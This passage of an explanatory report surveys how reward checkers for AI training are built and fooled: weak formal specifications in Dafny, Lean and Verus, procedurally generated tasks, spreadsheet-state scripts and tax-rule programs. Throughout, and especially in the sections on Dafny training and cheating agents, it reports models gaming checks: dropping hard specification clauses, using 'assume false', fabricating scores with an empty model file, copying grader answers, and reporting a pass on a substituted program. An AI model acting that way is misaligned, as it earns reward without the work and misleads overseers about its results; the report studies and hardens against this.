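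Without the second invariant, the verifier could prove only that n equals the length when the loop reaches the end of the array, not that x is absent, so it would reject the method even though the code is correct. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) describes Dafny's verifier as sound but not complete, since it sometimes fails to confirm a valid specification. Its soundness depends on the solver and the translation into logic having no bugs, and both are much larger than Lean's kernel. Lean can also check proofs about programs, but *AlgoVeri* (2026) notes that a person or model must guide the proof with tactics.

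A proof about `FirstPosition` covers arrays of every length, but it establishes only the properties in the specification. A version that needlessly searched the whole array again on every pass would be far slower and still satisfy all three postconditions.

### Strong and weak specifications

Suppose a sorting method takes a list s and returns a list t, with this postcondition:

```dafny
ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |t| ==> t[i] <= t[j]
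```

It requires t to be in ascending order. A method that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has no items out of order. Requiring t to have the same length as s would rule this out, but a list of zeros would still pass. The repair is to require t to be a rearrangement of s:

```dafny
ensures multiset(t) == multiset(s)
```

A multiset records which items a list contains and how many times each appears. For any list of whole numbers, exactly one output satisfies both postconditions, so a policy can't earn reward with a wrong output.

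A postcondition is stronger than another if it rules out more outputs. A stronger precondition rules out more inputs, which makes the programmer's job easier. If a policy could add `requires |s| == 0`, its sorting method would only have to handle the empty list.

### When the policy writes the specification

Yan and colleagues trained models to write specifications for existing Dafny code. At first they rewarded any specification that compiled and that Dafny could prove. Dafny then proved a larger share of the specifications, but they got weaker because the models learned to leave out clauses that were hard to prove.

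They then added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference. If P and Q are the reference's precondition and postcondition, and P′ and Q′ are the model's, Dafny has to prove

$$P \Rightarrow P' \qquad\text{and}\qquad P \Rightarrow (Q' \Rightarrow Q)$$

The first condition prevents the model from excluding inputs that the reference permits. The second requires that, on those inputs, every output that satisfies the model's postcondition Q′ also satisfies the reference's postcondition Q. A sorting specification that requires only ascending order fails the second condition, because for a non-empty input, an empty output list satisfies Q′ but not Q.

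The new reward stopped the decline in quality and slightly lowered the share that Dafny proved. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the references for the training data, so a specification could match its reference and still be too weak.

Counting proved programs can also mislead when a model writes the specification without any such training. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) describes a system that raised the share of programs passing the verifier by 43 to 60 percentage points on three benchmarks, but raised the share that also met the stated requirements by only 36 to 52 points. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026), which covers 400 problems in C, Java, Rust and Python, also found failures that a proof against the model's own specification can miss.

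### Testing specifications with wrong outputs

A policy cannot weaken a fixed specification that people have written or reviewed, but the specification may have been weak from the start. *VeriContest*, a benchmark released in May 2026, tests for such weaknesses using outputs that a good postcondition must reject.

The benchmark has 1,006 problems from the programming sites LeetCode and Codeforces. Each comes with a description in English, a Verus specification, Rust code that the site accepted, and a proof that the code meets the specification. Each problem also has an average of 246 positive tests, which pair a valid input with the right output, and 2,255 negative tests, which pair a valid input with a wrong output.

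The wrong outputs come from three sources. A language model writes plausible but flawed programs, a mutation tool makes small changes to the correct code, and a program alters correct outputs directly. Another program, Post2Exe, turns each postcondition into code that accepts or rejects an output. It can convert 85% of the postconditions, and people review the rest.

This process found 60 postconditions that were too weak, even though experts had already reviewed the specifications. In one problem, the program must return the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 twice if the number is absent. The postcondition didn't require each returned value to be −1 or at least 0, so it accepted the answer −9 and −8. A checker that uses such a postcondition is unsound for the intended task. *VeriContest* calls the postcondition "incomplete" because it captures only part of the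 requirement.

A postcondition that rejects every negative test may still accept a wrong output that nobody generated.

*VeriContest* tested ten models on each part of the work separately and on all of it together. For the proof task, each model received a correct specification and correct code. The table shows the share of problems that five of the models solved in one attempt:

| Model | Specification | Code | Proof | All three together |
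|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.2% | 97.5% | 13.8% | 6.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27.2% | 95.4% | 12.5% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.6% | 94.1% | 12.9% | 3.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.3% | 93.8% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0.4% | 82.5% | 4.6% | 0.2% |

The models wrote code from the English description. When GPT-5.5 received only the formal specification, its code score fell to 77.4%. A common mistake was to copy number types that exist only in Verus specifications into the running program.

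Single-attempt scores understate what the models can do with feedback. On a sample of 200 problems, GPT-5.5 proved 14.5% after one round of revision using Verus's error messages and 48.5% after up to ten rounds. With ten independent attempts and no feedback, it proved only 20.5%.

The September version of the benchmark has 946 problems in its main set. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 92.2% for code and 14.0% for proofs on that version.

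### Training with Dafny's verdicts

The "Cowbell Packing" program, which returned 0 for every input, came from a training run in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*. The run used a staged reward that gave a program 1 if Dafny proved it correct, 0.1 if it compiled but Dafny couldn't prove it, and 0 otherwise. A program also earned 0 if it changed the specification or used a shortcut such as `assume false`, which introduces a contradiction from which Dafny can prove anything.

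The policy trained on 618 tasks, and its average reward on 265 held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. The thesis's abstract reports this as a rise from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the average includes partial rewards for programs that only compiled, so the share of programs that Dafny proved could have been as low as zero before training and 53.4% at the peak. By the end of the run, the reward had reached 0.752 on the training tasks but had fallen to 0.539 on the held-out tasks.

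According to the thesis, a rising reward does not by itself show better verification ability, because some of the reward came from tasks with trivial postconditions and some from tasks whose specifications gave away the solution.

To remove such tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2,334 Dafny tasks on difficulty, how well the specification matched the description, and how much of the solution the specification revealed. The filter kept 1,149. In a new run on the filtered tasks, the held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247, then fell to 0.097. The drop from the earlier reward of 0.581 doesn't measure how much of that reward was undeserved, because the filtered set also excluded easy tasks and drew on a wider range of sources.

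A third run used a larger model and allowed it four attempts per task, with Dafny's error messages after each failure. The share of held-out tasks it solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. The abstract gives the starting figure as 9.7%, but that is the final reward of the smaller model, which had only one attempt.

The model learned to write better first attempts but hardly learned to repair failed ones. Of the 90 successful validation attempts in the logs, 87 were first attempts. After a failure, the model often submitted almost empty code.

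### Rewarding part of a proof

When a policy has to write both code and proof, every attempt in a group may fail, and a pass-or-fail reward then gives GRPO no training signal. Ma and colleagues instead reward each attempt for the share of proof obligations it satisfies.

They sort the obligations into five categories: postconditions, preconditions of any methods the code calls, safety, loop invariants and termination. For each category c, they fix the number of obligations N_c before the policy starts. If e_c obligations in that category fail, the share satisfied is r_c = max(0, N_c − e_c)/N_c. The partial score is the weighted average

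$$\Omega = \frac{\sum_c w_c\, r_c}{\sum_c w_c}$$

taken over the categories that the task uses. When the policy writes code, postconditions have weight 1 and safety has weight 0.5. Suppose a task has three postconditions and two safety obligations, and an attempt fails only one postcondition. Its score is (2/3 + 0.5)/1.5, or about 0.78. A full proof earns a bonus of 2, for a total of 3.

The numbers are fixed in advance, so the policy can't earn credit by adding trivial obligations, such as the invariant `true`. A separate audit compares the submitted specification with the original and checks for shortcuts like `assume false`. An attempt that changes the specification scores at most 0, and one that assumes what it should prove scores −2 or less, below the −1.5 for submitting nothing.

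Ma and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs that people wrote. They report the share of held-out tasks on which Dafny accepted the result and the specification was intact:

| Reward used in training | Writing only the proof | Writing code and proof |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Pass or fail | 75.2% | 71.0% |
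| Share of obligations, plus bonus | 76.7% | 93.5% |

Partial credit made little difference when the policy only had to add a proof to correct code, but a large difference when it had to write both. Each training run's figure is for the saved version of the model that did best on the held-out tasks, so the results look somewhat better than they would on fresh tasks. The code-and-proof runs also used a second model trained to complete proofs. Without it, the 93.5% result would have been 88.7%.

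Without this training, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95.4% on the proof task and 97.6% on the combined one. Each model could take up to 20 turns with Dafny's feedback, which helps explain why these scores are much higher than those on *VeriContest*. The benchmarks also differ in language and difficulty.

The audit protects a specification from the policy, but the specification can still describe the wrong task. Ma and colleagues also used SWE-Proof, which pairs each of 500 issues from SWE-bench Verified with a specification of the behaviour the fix requires. The policy had to write a small Python program that provably meets the specification, and a patch for the real project. The proof covers only the program, so the patch can still be wrong. After training, up to 89.9% of attempts on held-out issues included a fully proved program, but at most 72.5% of the patches passed the project's hidden tests.

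### Results on Verina

Verina is a set of 189 Lean tasks covering data structures, algorithms and mathematical properties. In an early evaluation of nine models, at least one model solved 25.4% of the tasks, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026). More recent systems write code for these tasks that nearly always passes tests. *WybeCoder* (2026) reports that its system's success on tests approached 100% with more attempts, while success at proofs rose much more slowly.

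How hard a proof is depends heavily on what the specification demands. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026), a prover succeeded on 84.1% of specifications about edge cases, but on only 31.0% of those that state an explicit contract. A high success rate may therefore partly reflect undemanding specifications.

### Verifying cryptographic code

*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes an industrial project, funded by the Ethereum Foundation, to verify code from systems that run a program and produce a short certificate that it ran correctly. A mistake in the systems' arithmetic could make every certificate worthless without anyone noticing.

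The project works in four steps.

1. A tool, Aeneas or Hax, translates the Rust code into Lean.
2. Engineers write a specification or take a definition from a library of formal cryptography.
3. Engineers and two AI provers, Aristotle and Aleph, write the proofs.
4. Lean's kernel checks every proof.

Klaus and colleagues applied this to eight pieces of code, including arithmetic on finite number systems and a check that an item belongs to a data set. One piece combines two values of a polynomial, lo and hi, with a random number β:

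$$\left(lo + hi + \beta\,(lo - hi)\,x^{-1}\right) \cdot 2^{-1} \bmod p$$

They proved that none of its 13 arithmetic operations exceeds the computer's 64-bit limit, and that the result matches the library's definition. Both hold when p² is below 2^64 and every input is below p.

For another function, they stated six theorems. Aleph proved two of them in February 2026, and the other four still have `sorry` in place of a proof, although the summary table lists all six as proved. The description of one of the two proved theorems gives a limit on the function's result for all calls, but the formal statement covers only calls in which one optional input is missing. The kernel was right to accept the proof, but someone who read only the description would think the proof covered more.

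The paper reports that the work took far less effort than verifying a whole system, but doesn't give the hours. Yan and colleagues put the effort of proving seL4, a small operating-system kernel, at about 20 person-years. The AI provers were reliable on simple arithmetic and on proofs that work through a program's branches. People still had to design the specifications, find the loop invariants and choose the mathematical definitions.

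Users still have to trust the specifications and the translation from Rust. Klaus and colleagues cite an independent analysis that found differences between some Rust code and Hax's translation of it. They also rewrote the core of the polynomial code in simpler Rust because Aeneas couldn't translate the production version. They describe the two versions as equivalent, but the Lean proof covers only the rewrite.

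A model can make this kind of substitution without being asked. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* describes a case in which people gave an early version of Gemini a deliberately faulty sorting program and asked the model to write a test for it. The model wrote a correct version of the program, ran the test on that version and reported a pass.

### Software without an agreed specification

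Most software has no precise specification, and the people who use it may disagree about what it should do. *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that every formal method has difficulty with the gaps between the properties people want, the specification, the program and the real world. Requirements also change, and a new feature usually means that somebody has to revise the specification and often the proof.

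Writing specifications also takes a lot of time. Yan and colleagues cite an estimate of about 220 hours for two computer scientists to specify 50 beginner-level programs, or more than four hours per program. Real projects need much longer specifications, with a median of 117 lines in SWE-Proof compared with 16 in DafnyBench. According to Galois' *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods*, clients must pay for most of this work before they see any benefit.

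Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, proposes that people check the specification and leave the verifier to check that the code meets it. A specification can be much shorter than the code and its proof, so it can take less time to read. People still have to decide what they want, which Miranda thinks they may be unable to delegate. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* similarly argues for using language models to help people write and test specifications.

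A specification can be useful without being complete. People who disagree about what a program should do can still agree that it must never read outside an array. For some software, a simple, slow program can also serve as the specification for a fast one. But neither approach helps with a requirement such as "easy to use", which nobody knows how to state precisely.

The objection applies less to training than to verifying all software, because trainers can choose tasks that have good specifications. But they still have to find enough of these tasks, which are concentrated in areas like algorithms and cryptography. Replacing proofs with tests doesn't avoid the problem, because if people can't agree which outputs are wrong, they can't write a reliable test or a reliable postcondition.

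## Generating tasks together with their checkers

Most of the methods above are ways to check existing tasks. A designer can instead write both a program that generates tasks and a checker that works for all of them. This is called procedural generation, and it can supply as many new tasks as a training run needs.

### A puzzle built from a hidden solution

Suppose the task is to order conference talks, given that some must come before others. The generator picks a random order and keeps it hidden. It then picks pairs of talks and turns each pair into a clue that is true of the hidden order.

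```python
import random
from itertools import combinations

def make_task(n, clues, seed):
    rng = random.Random(seed)
    talks = [f"T{i}" for i in range(1, n + 1)]
    hidden = rng.sample(talks, n)
    before = rng.sample(list(combinations(hidden, 2)), clues)
    return talks, before

def check(answer, talks, before):
    if sorted(answer) != sorted(talks):
        return False
    return all(answer.index(a) < answer.index(b) for a, b in before)
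```

A template then turns each clue into a sentence, such as "T3 must come before T4". If there are four talks and the clues are "T1 before T2" and "T3 before T4", six of the 24 possible orders are valid. The checker accepts all six because it tests answers against the clues, without using the hidden order. The hidden order only guarantees that a valid answer exists.

The settings `n` and `clues` control the difficulty. Ten talks have about 3.6 million possible orders, but the checker still needs just one pass through the clues. Extra clues make a random guess less likely to pass. With four talks, a random order passes a quarter of the time with the two clues above, but only once in 24 with all six possible clues.

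Trainers can use such settings to keep tasks at a difficulty where the policy sometimes passes and sometimes fails, which GRPO needs. In *Reasoning Gym*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) tried this on spelling words backwards. They started with three-letter words and lengthened them whenever the policy's success rate passed 70%. The policy learned faster and performed better at the end than one trained on all word lengths from the start.

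A question meant to have a single answer needs an extra check. If the question were which talk comes third, the clues might allow several answers, and a checker that used the hidden order would reject all but one of them. The generator would have to confirm that the clues allow only one answer before using the question.

### What construction does not guarantee

The checker tests answers against the task as the code represents it, but the policy is given only the text. If the template used "immediately before" where the code tests only for "before", the checker would accept wrong answers.

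The values a generator draws can also make a task impossible. *VeRA* (2026) turns an existing problem into three programs, which draw the values, write the question and compute the answer. In one example, a circle of radius R passes through a triangle's corners, and a circle of radius r inside the triangle touches all three sides. Under a stated condition on the circles' centres, the product of two sides is 6Rr, so R = 14 and r = 5 give 420. Such a triangle exists only if R is more than twice r. A generator that doesn't enforce this could draw R = 6 and r = 4, and the answer program would still return 144.

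Designers can catch some of these faults with a second program. *Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation* (2024) pairs each generator of grid puzzles with a solver, and keeps only the examples that the solver gets right.

Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026), in *Reasoning Core*, looked for faults in existing task collections. They had a small language model attempt easy versions of the tasks, because failures on those are easy to diagnose. Stronger models and then people reviewed every attempt that didn't earn full reward. Reviewing only those attempts can't expose a checker that accepts everything, so models also reviewed the source code. The audit confirmed serious faults in 13 of 105 Reasoning Gym tasks and in nine generators from SynLogic, another collection of logic tasks. For example, one Reasoning Gym checker gave full marks to any answer that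 wasn't empty, and one SynLogic generator could print clues that contradicted its stored solution.

A checker that accepts every answer gives GRPO no training signal. A stored solution that contradicts a puzzle's clues can do the same harm as a wrong answer key.

Sileo and colleagues found similar faults in early versions of their own 50 generators, such as places where mathematical notation and the programming language Python differ. For example, Python rounds 2.5 to 2, while most people learn to round it up. They corrected their own tasks repeatedly before publication but audited the other collections only afterwards, so the fault counts can't be used to rank the collections. The faults do show that a checker can be wrong even when a program generates both it and the task.

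### Reasoning Gym and ReSyn

Reasoning Gym is a library of more than 100 task generators, each with a checker, covering algebra, logic, graphs, games and other subjects. People wrote both the generators and the checkers. Stojanovski and colleagues favoured tasks with many possible answers, which makes lucky guesses rarer.

Training on some of these tasks helped with others. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained only on algorithmic tasks improved from 24% to 53% on the library's algebra tasks and from 1% to 23% on geometry. But training on algebra or games slightly lowered scores on a set of abstract grid puzzles.

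*ReSyn* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write the generators and checkers too.

1. The model reads sample problems from two reasoning benchmarks and proposes topics. People add others, mostly from computer science, and remove topics that rules can't check, which leaves about 100.
2. For each topic, the model writes eight environments. Each has a generator with a difficulty setting, a template for the question and a checker.
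3. The model then acts as a judge of the code. An environment passes if its checker needs no stored answer, or if a program can solve the task much more easily than somebody working by hand.
4. The judge also reads sample questions, looking for missing information and loopholes. The model can revise a rejected environment, which the system discards if it fails again.
5. The model attempts tasks at five difficulty levels. The system keeps an environment only if the success rate falls clearly as the difficulty rises.

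About half of the environments survived, 418 in all. In one of them, the policy must find the cheapest path from the top left to the bottom right of a grid, moving only right or down and paying the number in each square:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 |

Always stepping to the lower-cost neighbour gives a total cost of 25. The lowest-cost path goes down the left side and along the bottom, for a total of 24. The checker computes the lowest cost square by square and compares it with the policy's number, without requiring the path.

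The difficulty test removes checkers that accept or reject nearly everything, because the model's success rate stays flat as the tasks get harder, but it could miss a subtler fault. If the checker had used the cheaper-neighbour rule, its answers would often be right on small grids and wrong on large ones, so the model's success rate would still fall with difficulty. The judge might notice the mistake in the code, but the same model wrote the code, judged it and attempted the tasks, so it could repeat the same misunderstanding at every stage. He, Weir and colleagues accept that some checkers give wrong rewards, but don't report how many.

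The table shows results on benchmarks outside both collections. The Reasoning Gym models were trained only on that collection's mathematical tasks. BBH is a set of 23 varied reasoning tasks, and BBEH is a harder version of it.

| Training tasks | Model | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | GSM8K | 77.1% | 77.6% |
| Reasoning Gym | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | MATH | 45.1% | 46.2% |
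| Reasoning Gym | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | GSM8K | 76.2% | 76.7% |
| Reasoning Gym | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | MATH | 48.5% | 58.2% |
| ReSyn | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | BBH | 65.9% | 75.2% |
| ReSyn | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | BBEH | 11.2% | 14.3% |
| ReSyn | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | GSM8K | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| ReSyn | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | AIME 2024 | 9.8% | 14.0% |

Of the four Reasoning Gym results, only Qwen's gain on MATH is clearly larger than the measurement error. ReSyn's gains are more consistent, but BBH is not entirely independent of the training tasks, because it was one of the two benchmarks used as sources of topics. The BBH gain also shrinks from 9.3 points to 2.8 when both models are given three worked examples first, so the trained model may partly have learned how to approach an unfamiliar question without examples. On BBEH, always giving the most common answer to each kind of task would score 13.1%,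 about a point below the trained model.

He, Weir and colleagues also tested whether having the model write checkers matters. When the model instead solved each problem in prose and its answers served as the answer key, the BBH score was only 68.8%. When it wrote code to compute the answer key, the score was 74.9%, almost the same as with checkers. Most of the benefit on BBH therefore seems to come from running code. On BBEH, the three methods scored within half a point of each other.

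### Scripts that inspect the final state

A program can also generate tasks in ordinary software. The agent receives an instruction and a computer set up with the files and applications for the task. It clicks and types until it finishes, and a script then inspects the resulting files, settings or database records.

*UI-Mate* (2026), from the Chinese company Tencent, describes an agent trained on tasks of this kind. An automatic generator prepares the starting state and a reference end state in which the task is complete. The script R must satisfy

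$$R(\text{start}) = 0, \qquad R(\text{reference end}) = 1$$

so it has to reject the computer as the agent finds it and accept the finished version. The admission check for repository tasks works in the same way. The condition removes tasks that are already complete at the start and scripts that can never be satisfied.

It doesn't show that the script matches the instruction. Suppose a spreadsheet has the figures 120, 80, 45 and 55 in cells B2 to B5, and the instruction is to make B6 show their total and keep it up to date if the figures change. One possible script checks that B6 displays 300. Another checks that B6 contains exactly the formula `=SUM(B2:B5)`. Both satisfy the condition, and both are wrong:

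| Contents of B6 | Follows the instruction? | Script that looks for 300 | Script that looks for the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty (start) | No | Rejects | Rejects |
| `=SUM(B2:B5)` (reference end) | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| 300, typed in | No | Accepts | Rejects |
| `=B2+B3+B4+B5` | Yes | Accepts | Rejects |

To make such mistakes less likely, Tencent's system has one agent build the states and another write the script. The second agent works from the task description and doesn't see how the first reached the reference. Both can still misread the description in the same way, so *UI-Mate* treats meeting the condition as evidence only that the parts of a task are consistent with each other.

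The system then tests each script on two more kinds of end state. The script should reject a "hard negative", which is a plausible but wrong result such as the typed 300, and accept an "alternative positive", which is a correct result reached differently, such as the longer formula. Real attempts by agents expose further problems. The system may repair the script, the files, the reference or an ambiguous instruction, and the repaired task has to pass all the tests again.

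A better script for the spreadsheet would change B2 to 130 and check that B6 becomes 310. It gives the right verdict on all four rows of the table, but it would also accept `=B2+180`, which leaves out the other three figures. The extra tests catch only the mistakes that a person or model wrote them to catch.

The finished agent completed 41.0% of the tasks in Tencent's own benchmark of long office jobs, compared with 23.3% for the model it started from. The agent also learned by imitating recorded runs, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of the checked tasks alone.

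### Scale, and agents that cheat the script

Companies now train on many environments at once. NVIDIA reports in a developer guide that it trained its Nemotron 3 Super model with 21 checkers and 37 datasets, and that the model made about 1.2 million attempts. NVIDIA uses "verifier" for any program that produces a score, including reward models and LLM judges, so some of the 21 may not be automatic checks in the sense used here.

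The guide recommends running a new checker on 50 to 100 outputs and reading the scores before training. This finds common errors with little effort but can easily miss rare ones.

An agent with access to files can also look for ways to pass a checking script without doing the task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models jobs such as searching logs and processing data, in environments with realistic weaknesses. In one job, the agent had to train and evaluate a statistical model. The submission script checked only that a report contained three scores and that a model file existed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script, invented plausible scores and saved an empty model file. In another job, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to search a large log but instead copied precomputed answers from a file meant for the grader.

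The share of runs with such an exploit ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same underlying design as R1-Zero but was trained with much less reinforcement learning. The two models' later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

Thaman then hardened the environments, for instance by removing the agent's access to the grader's files. Once o3 could no longer open that file, it did the log search properly. Gupta and Joshi report that the overall exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8% after hardening, and the models completed as many tasks as before.

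Thaman counted a run as an exploit if the agent took a forbidden shortcut, even when the result was right, as it was in o3's case, so these are not false positive rates. A separate grader that the agent couldn't access recomputed the answers and caught the empty file.

The models had also finished training, so nothing rewarded them for repeating an exploit. At a rate of 0.8%, a training run the size of Nemotron's would include about 9,600 exploits, and training would reinforce any that earned a reward. Snowflake's run, for example, reinforced looking up the accepted patch.

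### Many checkers, few kinds of work

A collection with hundreds of checkers may still cover little of the work that people do. Many of ReSyn's topics, such as sorting, truth tables and the travelling salesman problem, are textbook material in algorithms or logic. Having a model write the environments produced more puzzles, but only on topics that rules can check, because the system had already removed the others. Stojanovski and colleagues acknowledge that generators struggle in fields that require broad knowledge or creativity, or where answers have no fixed structure.

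Puzzles could still be worth training on if the skills carry over to other tasks, and variety seems to help. He, Weir and colleagues held the number of training tasks at about 16,000 and changed how many environments they came from. The BBH score was 71.2% with 25 environments, 69.9% with 100 and 75.2% with 400, so the result doesn't establish a steady trend.

How well training on generated tasks carries over to other tasks also depends on the collection. Sileo and colleagues mixed generated tasks into the training of a 3-billion-parameter model, which learned by imitating correct answers instead of by RLVR. Their own collection raised the model's score from 43.6% to 45.3% on the BBH tasks set aside for testing. Reasoning Gym, SynLogic and a fourth collection lowered that score, although Reasoning Gym improved reading comprehension considerably.

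Part of the objection does not apply to software environments, because editing spreadsheets and moving files is real office work. But *UI-Mate* warns that automatic generation favours tasks that are easy to set up, so it produces many short tasks in a single application and few long ones across several. Tencent's system keeps a list of what each application can do and generates more tasks for the capabilities it has covered least.

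Its scripts are also limited to checking what is recorded in the computer's state. A script can confirm that a presentation has ten slides and a chart on the third, but not that its argument makes sense. Adding more scripts of this kind covers more applications, but they still can't detect an incoherent argument.

A puzzle designer can choose rules that are easy to check, but most real work doesn't allow this. In fields such as tax, the rules already exist, and a checker has to follow them as they stand.

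## Turning written rules into executable checks

Refund policies, tax codes and hospital protocols are written rules. A program can check a decision against them only where the rules depend on facts it can look up, compare or calculate.

Suppose a shop's rule is "refund within 30 days if the item is unused". A program can easily compare two dates, but deciding whether an item is unused can take judgement. Say a customer buys boots on 3 March and writes on 28 March that they pinched after an hour's wear indoors. Only 25 days have passed, but the rule doesn't define "unused", so it's unclear whether an hour indoors counts as use.

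### From a written rule to a verdict

A checker for this kind of task works in four steps.

1. Extraction: it turns the customer's message into facts, such as "25 days since purchase".
2. Encoding: somebody writes the rule as code, once for all cases.
3. Execution: the code runs on the facts and returns a decision.
4. Comparison: the checker compares this decision with the one in the model's answer, and the reasons the model gave with the facts that settled the case.

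The refund rule might become:

```python
def refund(days_since_purchase, unused):
    if days_since_purchase > 30:
        return "refuse"
    if unused is None:
        return "ask a person"
    return "refund" if unused else "refuse"
```

The value `None` means the known facts don't determine whether the item is unused. The code refuses a request on day 40 before reaching that line, whether or not anyone wore the boots. A rule with a vague condition can therefore provide a sound check for many cases, and trainers can limit themselves to those cases. The shop could also redefine "unused" as "seal unbroken", which code can check against a record, but then a customer who only opened the box would get no refund.

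Each step can introduce errors. The rule leaves open whether the 30 days start at purchase or delivery, so whoever encodes it has to decide. A checker that compares only decisions will accept a correct refusal even when the reason given is irrelevant, such as payment by card.

Extraction is the hardest step to make reliable, because people write loosely and leave things out. For example, "I got them on 3 March" could give the date of purchase or the date of delivery. The checker may also have to extract facts twice, once from the customer's message and once from the model's explanation. A generator that starts from known facts and writes the message avoids the first extraction, as long as the message states those facts correctly.

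Checkable rules take little work to extract from format instructions, such as those used to train *Tulu 3*. If the task is to write a friendly description of a kettle that is under 100 words and mentions the warranty, code can count the words and search for "warranty". But the search would accept "this kettle has no warranty", and the code can't check whether the description is friendly.

### Tax rules as programs

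*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) separates errors in encoding the rules from errors in extracting the facts. It uses a benchmark of nine sections of the US tax code, edited to remove ambiguity, and 100 cases in which the task is to calculate how much tax a person owes. People had already translated every section and case into Prolog, a programming language for deriving answers from stated facts and rules.

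| What GPT-5 had to do | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate the tax directly | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| Translate the rules and the case into Prolog | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| Translate only the case, given the human-written rules and five similar cases | 86 | 9 | 5 |

"No answer" means that the program failed to run properly or took more than ten seconds. The human-written rules give the right answer for every case when the facts are right, so the nine wrong answers in the last row must come from GPT-5's translation of the cases.

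Requiring two methods to agree reduces errors but leaves more cases unanswered. Jurayj and colleagues accepted an answer only if GPT-4.1's direct calculation matched the result of its Prolog code using the human-written rules. Under this test, 47 answers were right, none were wrong and 53 cases had no answer. Forty-seven answers are too few to rule out a true error rate of several percent. Trainers could use such a filter to produce answer keys, though it would probably discard the harder cases.

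Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, had models encode the rules too. They used US tax forms and their instructions, which are more concrete than the statutes behind them. Each calculated box on a form becomes one function in Lean, which serves here mainly as a programming language. One function computes the 2025 limit on the deduction for state and local taxes, which for most taxpayers is

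$$\text{limit} = \max\bigl(10{,}000,\; 40{,}000 - 0.3 \times \max(0,\ \text{income} - 500{,}000)\bigr)$$

Someone with an income of $550,000 can deduct up to $25,000. Nothing in this rule requires judgement.

The system runs the functions on a few tax returns with known values in every box, and the model rewrites any function that gives a wrong value. Han and colleagues then tested the programs on separate returns that accountants had written. GPT-6's programs got every return right, while GPT-6 with web search but no program got 66% right. Judging from the percentages, the 2025 programs were tested on 40 returns and the model alone on 50, so the comparison isn't exact. GPT-6's first drafts of the programs scored 95% for 2025 and 100% for 2024, so most of the gain came from writing a program rather than from repairing it.

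A perfect score on these returns doesn't show that the programs are correct, because the 2024 test returns used nearly every box but only 73% of the branches in the code. For a stricter test, Han and colleagues tried to prove that Claude Opus 5.5's functions for 50 random boxes always give the same result as a reference program, and succeeded for 43. Six of the other seven were wrong on some input, although Opus 5.5's repaired programs had filled in about 98% of boxes correctly on the test returns.

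In the seventh case, the reference program was wrong. It gave some widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 where the instructions specify $200,000. A checker built on that program would reward the wrong amount for every such taxpayer.

### Rewarding the right reasons

A model can reach the right decision for the wrong reasons, so a checker may need to grade the reasons too. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) does this for access rules, which allow or block a software agent's actions. Each case has ten facts, such as the tool, the user's role and any earlier violations. These facts have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can compute the decision for each one and work out which facts determine it.

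A set of facts is a sufficient reason for a decision if those facts guarantee it, whatever the other facts are. It is minimal if removing any fact makes it insufficient. If the shop refunds unused boots on day 25, the only minimal sufficient reason is the date together with the lack of use. If it refuses worn boots on day 40, there are two minimal sufficient reasons, because the date and the wear are each enough alone.

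The exact reward combines two measures. Precision P is the share of the cited facts that belong to at least one minimal reason. Recall R is the share of a minimal reason that the explanation cites, taking whichever minimal reason it covers best. The score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

with deductions for excessive length or a wrong decision. For the refund on day 25, citing the date and the lack of use scores 1. Adding the boots' price and colour lowers P to 0.5 and the score to 0.67.

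Arunkumar and colleagues then weakened the checker in seven ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model against each version for 150 steps. The exact checker also scored every attempt, but its scores did not affect training. The table shows how often each checker gives the worse of two explanations the higher score, and the model's true score after training, measured on 96 cases from unseen rule sets. The model scored 0.731 before training. Where the table lists two scores, they come from two separate runs.

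| Checker used in training | Weakness | Prefers the worse explanation | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0% | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Decision only | Ignores the reasons | 45% | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | Checks only how far the cited facts settle the decision | 21% | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Has no penalty for irrelevant facts | 19% | 0.692 |
| Noisy extraction | Misreads whether each fact is cited 15% of the time | 19% | 0.678, 0.648 |
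| Coarse categories | Treats some related facts as the same | 4% | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one rule | 7% | 0.875, 0.840 |
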